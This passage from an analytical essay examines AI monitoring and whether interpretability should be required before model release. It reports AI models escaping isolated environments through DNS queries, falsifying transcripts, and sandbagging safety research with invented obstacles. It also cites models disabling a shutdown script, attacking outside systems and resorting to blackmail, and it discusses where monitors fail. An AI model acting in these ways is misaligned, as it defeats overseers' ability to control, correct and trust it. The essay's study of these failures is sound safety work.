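The clearest success came in September. During a training run, a model used DNS queries (the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones) to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. If this was a frontier run, and OpenAI already used the arrangement it described in October, the traffic never went through the activation probes, and the model that read the transcript flagged the activity.

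The replay of the July incident is weaker evidence. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running, and the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment. But OpenAI had expanded the monitoring system because of that incident, so the replay mostly tests whether the company fixed a problem it already knew about.

An earlier replay used sessions in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed cases was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, which may partly explain the low rating.

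OpenAI's monitoring system also had failures unrelated to the detectors' accuracy. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the version in use up to 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system didn't check the points at which agents condensed their earlier work. A gap of that size would reduce the 79 bad sessions caught by the cascade to about 71, whatever thresholds OpenAI set. OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the weaknesses the two groups found.

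Nobody knows how much else the monitors miss. When OpenAI described an earlier version, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company could not yet confidently measure how often its monitoring missed misbehaviour in real traffic, although its latest monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements from real use depend on which failures the monitors can detect, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

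In one known case, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed behaviour that resembled a danger people had already identified. AISI, Redwood Research and others had been looking for signs that AI systems might sabotage safety research, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most capable models, doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. According to OpenAI's report, which thezvi quotes, the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions, and the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

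The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capabilities tasks. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly.

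A larger random sample might not have helped, because an agent that gives up too early looks like ordinary incompetence to a reviewer reading one session at a time, who has little reason to flag it. The researchers could measure the pattern only when they compared averages over two sets of matched tasks, and they ran that comparison because people working with the model were already suspicious.

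## Explanation as a condition of release

OpenAI's monitors look for problems in models that are already deployed. A stricter policy would withhold a model from users until its developer could explain what happens inside it. Anthropic raised this possibility in the first version of its safety policy in 2023, suggesting that approving very dangerous models might require interpretability methods that didn't yet exist. A year later, the company outlined the argument those methods would have to support.

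### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for an imagined future model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or cheat on their safety tests. The sketch based on interpretability has to support the claims that the model can't sabotage the developer's work or oversight without setting off a monitor that reads its features, and that it can't behave well in tests and badly in real use without getting caught.

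The imagined developers take these steps:

1. Train dictionaries of features on every layer of the model.
2. List the human concepts that bear on sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. Have a weaker model label all the features, and pick out those that match. Add any that fire when researchers instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
3. Have people sort the candidates. A feature for deception might be of moderate concern, and one for intent to carry out a harmful plan of high concern.
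4. Monitor these features whenever the model runs. A high-concern feature ends the session. If such features fire more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
5. Run the safety tests twice, telling the model once that it is in a test and once that nobody is monitoring it. Each time, steer a "truth" feature to make the model believe the statement. Its conduct should be equally good in both versions.
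6. Never use the features in training, so that the model has no reason to learn to avoid them.

The argument depends only on at least one flagged feature firing whenever the model reasons its way to serious sabotage. The features need not be the real units of the model's reasoning. To check this, the developers train three models to misbehave in ways they consider plausible. At least one flagged feature has to fire during every act of sabotage, the flagged features have to stay inactive in harmless situations, and disabling them has to prevent the sabotage. A red team then tries to build misaligned models that get past the whole procedure, and a blue team has to catch them.

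### Covering the features nobody has found

A monitor for flagged features is useless if the dictionary lacks the one that matters. Anthropic's proposed answer is to measure how rare a dangerous feature could be. The developers find out how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (B), and how many times a concept has to occur in a dictionary's training data before the dictionary learns a feature for it (R). They then train the dictionary on a large enough fraction f of the model's original training text:

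f × B ≥ R

If planting a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and learning a feature takes 100 occurrences, a tenth of the training text contains enough examples on average. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, running the model over that tenth would cost $2 million at an assumed $1 per million tokens, which a large developer could afford. But if learning a feature takes 2,000 occurrences, even the full training text contains too few examples.

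Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment might require an unreasonable number of examples or features. In the test on artificial activations described earlier, common types of autoencoder missed most of the directions that occurred rarely, which gives some reason to expect this problem. The argument also assumes that accidental misalignment needs at least as many examples as a deliberate backdoor. This assumption is plausible for habits a model picks up from text, but it is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own behaviour and the original text may contain no examples of the problem.

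Three test models are also very few. Even a procedure that missed 63% of misaligned models would have a 5% chance of catching three out of three (0.37³). To show with the usual 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, the developers would have to catch 59 out of 59. These figures also assume that the planted models are a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, but researchers can plant only the problems they have thought of.

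A single act of sabotage in which no flagged feature fired would refute the central claim. A win for the red team is harder to interpret, because a blue team that loses a round, improves its methods and wins every later round may have fixed the fault or merely adapted to that red team's style. Anthropic didn't settle how high the standard should be, and concluded that none of its three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

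### How current tools fare

In May 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment that bears on whether researchers can pick out the right features. Two features in one model fired on the word "green" and appeared to have the same meaning. When researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The model used the second feature for the numerical colour codes found on web pages. When researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

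The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which. In a group of five, random guessing would rank the right feature third on average. Opus 4.7 did only slightly better, with an average rank equivalent to 2.8, when it saw the passages that made each feature fire, which most labels rely on. This improved to 2.4 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into.

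The same problem arose with a dangerous behaviour, blackmail. Only one of several features related to desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to it when the researchers turned the feature up. The others seemed to concern talking about desperation. An overseer who monitored only those others would miss the blackmail, and one who monitored all the features would get an alarm whenever a user brought up desperation.

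The sketch allows almost no false alarms. If "a handful" means five and the model handles a million sessions, at most five harmless sessions can set off a high-concern feature. At the 1% false-positive rate that Anthropic's self-assessment method reportedly achieves, the developer would reach the fifth false alarm after about 500 sessions and soon have to withdraw the model. Showing in advance that the rate is below five in a million would take about 600,000 harmless sessions without an alarm.

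Anthropic points out that a feature for intending harm would probably fire even when the model is only writing about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. OpenAI's toxic persona feature has the same drawback. The developers might have to monitor circuits instead, but they would have to trace connections for every session, and error nodes would hide some of those connections.

Disabling the features would also have to stop the bad behaviour in every test model, but subtracting the toxic persona feature worked much better on some of OpenAI's models than on others.

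Anthropic's audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive is the closest match to the contest between the teams. In that audit, agents without the training data won at most 15% of the time. Under the sketch, the blue team must catch every model, though catching one is easier than in the audit because catching it in the act counts.

Making a model believe that nobody is monitoring it may be the hardest step. Suppressing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 didn't remove the signs of suspicion from its activations. Anthropic had also warned that steering could produce activations so unusual that the model notices something is wrong.

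The labelling step has a weakness that grows as models get stronger. The sketch uses a weaker model to write the labels because a strong one might mislabel features on purpose. If only a strong model can recognise the subtlest features, someone has to establish that it is safe before relying on its labels.

### Four possible rules

An overseer who wants an explanation before release has to specify how much explanation is enough. The overseer could require an explanation of the whole model, a stated share of it, or only the components behind certain dangerous behaviours. Instead of explaining the model itself, the developer could be required to show that its tools find problems planted in similar models.

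| Rule | What it would block today | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | Every frontier language model | Dangers that explainers misunderstand |
| Explain 90% | Nearly all models or very few, depending on the measure | A rare mechanism in the other 10% |
| Explain the components behind listed dangerous behaviours | Models that have behaved dangerously for unknown reasons | Behaviour that no test has brought out |
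| Show that internal tools find planted problems | Any model whose developer's tools fail | Problems unlike the planted ones |

No frontier model could be released if it had to be fully explained first. Even Cammarata's optimistic audit of single neurons left some of their uses unexplained, and it didn't cover how the neurons work together.

If a release rule required developers to explain a percentage of a model, they would have every reason to choose the measure that suits them. Qwen3-32B would pass a 90% rule that counted neuron uses with one main meaning. Claude 3 Sonnet would fail if the rule measured the variance that published dictionaries explain. GPT-4 would pass if it measured the share of loss recovered, which makes substitutes look much better than they are. Bushnaq (2024) suggests in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary that captured only half of a model's features,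 or even a tenth, might raise the prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit, which is one reason to distrust such scores.

A rule requiring developers to explain listed behaviours would use researchers' time better, because they would know where to start. Opus 4.6's habit of answering English prompts in Russian would have met the requirement, since investigators traced it to faulty training data. Claude Mythos 5 would still be held back, because Anthropic has found no single root cause for its attack on outside systems. But a developer who tests less has less to explain, so someone else would have to choose the tests.

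The rule would also have to define what counts as an explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused. It had been told to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This explanation of the behaviour is convincing, and the researchers reached it without examining the model's activations. If the rule required an explanation in terms of the model's internal components, this one would be rejected and the researchers would have to do more laborious work.

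The planted-problem rule tests the developer's tools and investigators more than the model. If the trigger were a fixed tag, several of the anomaly detectors described earlier would pass easily. If the planted problem were the hidden motive in Haiku 3.5 and the pass mark were 50%, Anthropic's auditing agents would fail by a wide margin. Whoever chooses the planted problem therefore largely decides the result. Still, it is the only one of the four rules that produces a measured detection rate, and a regulator could raise the pass mark as the tools improve.

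### The price of waiting

Withholding a model over a false alarm does more harm than any other response, because every user goes without it. Anthropic saw this problem in another of its sketches, in which developers treat the model as a possible enemy and monitor it with weaker, trusted models. They could end up delaying a release because their monitoring wasn't accurate enough, despite having "essentially zero concrete evidence that the model is actually a threat".

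In 2025, Anthropic wrote the first real safety case of this kind, a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developers. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, recounts that the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The report was 60 pages long and covered nine routes to catastrophe. Anthropic had released the model before finishing the report, so the analysis did not delay the release.

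If the report had been a condition of release, Anthropic could have lost its place in the market. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called even a six-week delay to the company's next model substantial. His reason, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, was that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. An explanation that took six months would use up that lead, unless competitors had to follow the same rule. The comparison is rough, since a second report should take less time than the first. But the Opus 4 report didn't try to explain the whole model, which would presumably take much longer.

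### What developers show before release

No developer or legislature appears to require an explanation of a model's internals as a condition of release. Anthropic publishes the most evidence about its models' internals. Its audit of Opus 4.6 used activation translations, and its system cards for later models report experiments on suppressed representations. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic considers these findings when it judges a model, but they aren't a test the model has to pass.

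The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out capability thresholds and the precautions it recommends for the whole industry once models cross them, but it loosens what Anthropic promises to do alone. In a list of complaints reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this version abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin is right, the policy no longer obliges Anthropic to hold back a model because it can't fully explain it.

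OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. The evidence it describes is about behaviour. OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests of known failures, observations from training and real use, and auditing agents that keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core part of its safety cases. In the observations from real use, activation probes only help select sessions for review.

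Behavioural tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might fear the reverse. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were somewhat useful for comparing models. An explanation of the internals could show why behaviour differs between the two settings, but OpenAI has made progress on this question with experiments on what models think a test is for.

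Investigators don't always look inside a model, even after a serious incident. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the July break-in at Hugging Face, and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear. The agents had tried to work out how to falsify their transcripts, and METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. This is a strong reason to want evidence the agents hadn't written. But the main model was no longer available for questioning, even to OpenAI's own researchers.

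That model also shows a gap in any rule about release. OpenAI told METR that it was a research model not meant for production, so a condition on public release would not have applied to it. Anthropic's sketch avoids this gap by monitoring internal use as well.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories commit to assess serious risks, reduce them, and justify to the regulator why the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could offer interpretability results as part of that justification, but the code as published doesn't require it to explain the model's internals.

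California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it doesn't require them to explain a model's internal structure before releasing it. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the regulator and use another to make their real decisions.

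Amodei's proposals of November 2026 go further than either. Mathur lists five elements: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and controls on the pace of development. Companies would have to assess risks from alignment and monitoring before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. A regulator could use that power to block a model because nobody understood it, but nothing in Mathur's account would require the regulator to do so or the developer to supply an explanation.

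thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that they would be hard to game, since a reluctant company could fill a risk report with little of substance. The same doubt applies to a duty to explain. A developer could meet it with thousands of plausible feature labels, and labels for a randomised network can score about as well as those for a working one. Evaluators inside the company would be better placed to notice, but thezvi adds that the companies which promised them the access of an employee haven't fully delivered it.

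On 4 December, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, proposed a list of measures that also leaves out any duty to explain. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (in Chinese) reports that the list includes capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. The monitoring tests are the closest to the interpretability sketch, because they check whether the overseer's tools would work against that particular model.

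### Two laboratories change course

Lawmakers could hardly demand a complete explanation of a model when the leading laboratories have stopped aiming for one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. They judged that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models working through long tasks.

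Their experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how closely a dictionary reproduced activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error made possible, or how small it had to be. The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Attempts to use autoencoders to make a model forget specific knowledge also went poorly. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, autoencoder features did no better than directions made from pairs of prompts.

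Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and they mention a case where researchers extracted a model's hidden goal. For a known concern, they recommend building a dataset about it and trying the simplest methods first. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but it only partly meets an overseer's needs. A dataset helps with dangers that somebody can already describe, and a release rule based on explanation is supposed to catch the dangers that nobody can describe yet.

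A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better.

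The change doesn't reflect a lower opinion of looking inside models. Lindsey argues that this work is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI, for example, has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic now runs monitors based on activation translation in production, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An argument for release that depended on these monitors would therefore assume they are more reliable than their builders claim.

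### The case for continuing

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This goal requires less than full explanation and is closer to the planted-problem rule than to the others. Lindsey's assessment and the auditing agents' record with the hidden motive both suggest that the goal was still some way off a month before the end of 2026, though the hidden-motive test was hard.

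Some researchers think the laboratories are giving up too early. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that choosing projects by their expected benefit steers people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and want part of the field to keep trying. They reply that researchers already favor such work because they enjoy it, so one more person will usually do more good on a practical problem. They also expect powerful AI fairly soon, which leaves less time for long projects to produce results, so someone who expects it decades from now has much less reason to agree.

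The evidence has also changed since the DeepMind team made its decision. Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model were interpretable, and that ordinary design improvements raised the share to 99 or 100% with no change in size or training data. If that holds for language models, developers may be making their models easier to explain without trying to. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* delighted several people at OpenAI. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited of them did not work on interpretability, while those who did called the essay fine. thezvi considers the result important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

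*The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) says that if developers could explain a model's internal structure, they could turn down the parts responsible for cheating or deception and monitor the running model with something close to a perfect brain scan. The essay also quotes an older warning from Chris Olah of Anthropic that much of what networks contain may be impossible to observe. Nanda likewise doubts that studying neurons can guarantee a complete picture, and a rule requiring full explanation would depend on that guarantee.

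*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends complete explanation as a research goal but proposes modest near-term goals. It argues that researchers could produce an interpretable GPT-1, the language model OpenAI released in 2018, by designing better measures of interpretability and steadily improving results on them. For larger models, its suggestions include the bridged sparse networks described earlier and Anthropic's circuit tracing, which gives up some rigour to work on frontier models.
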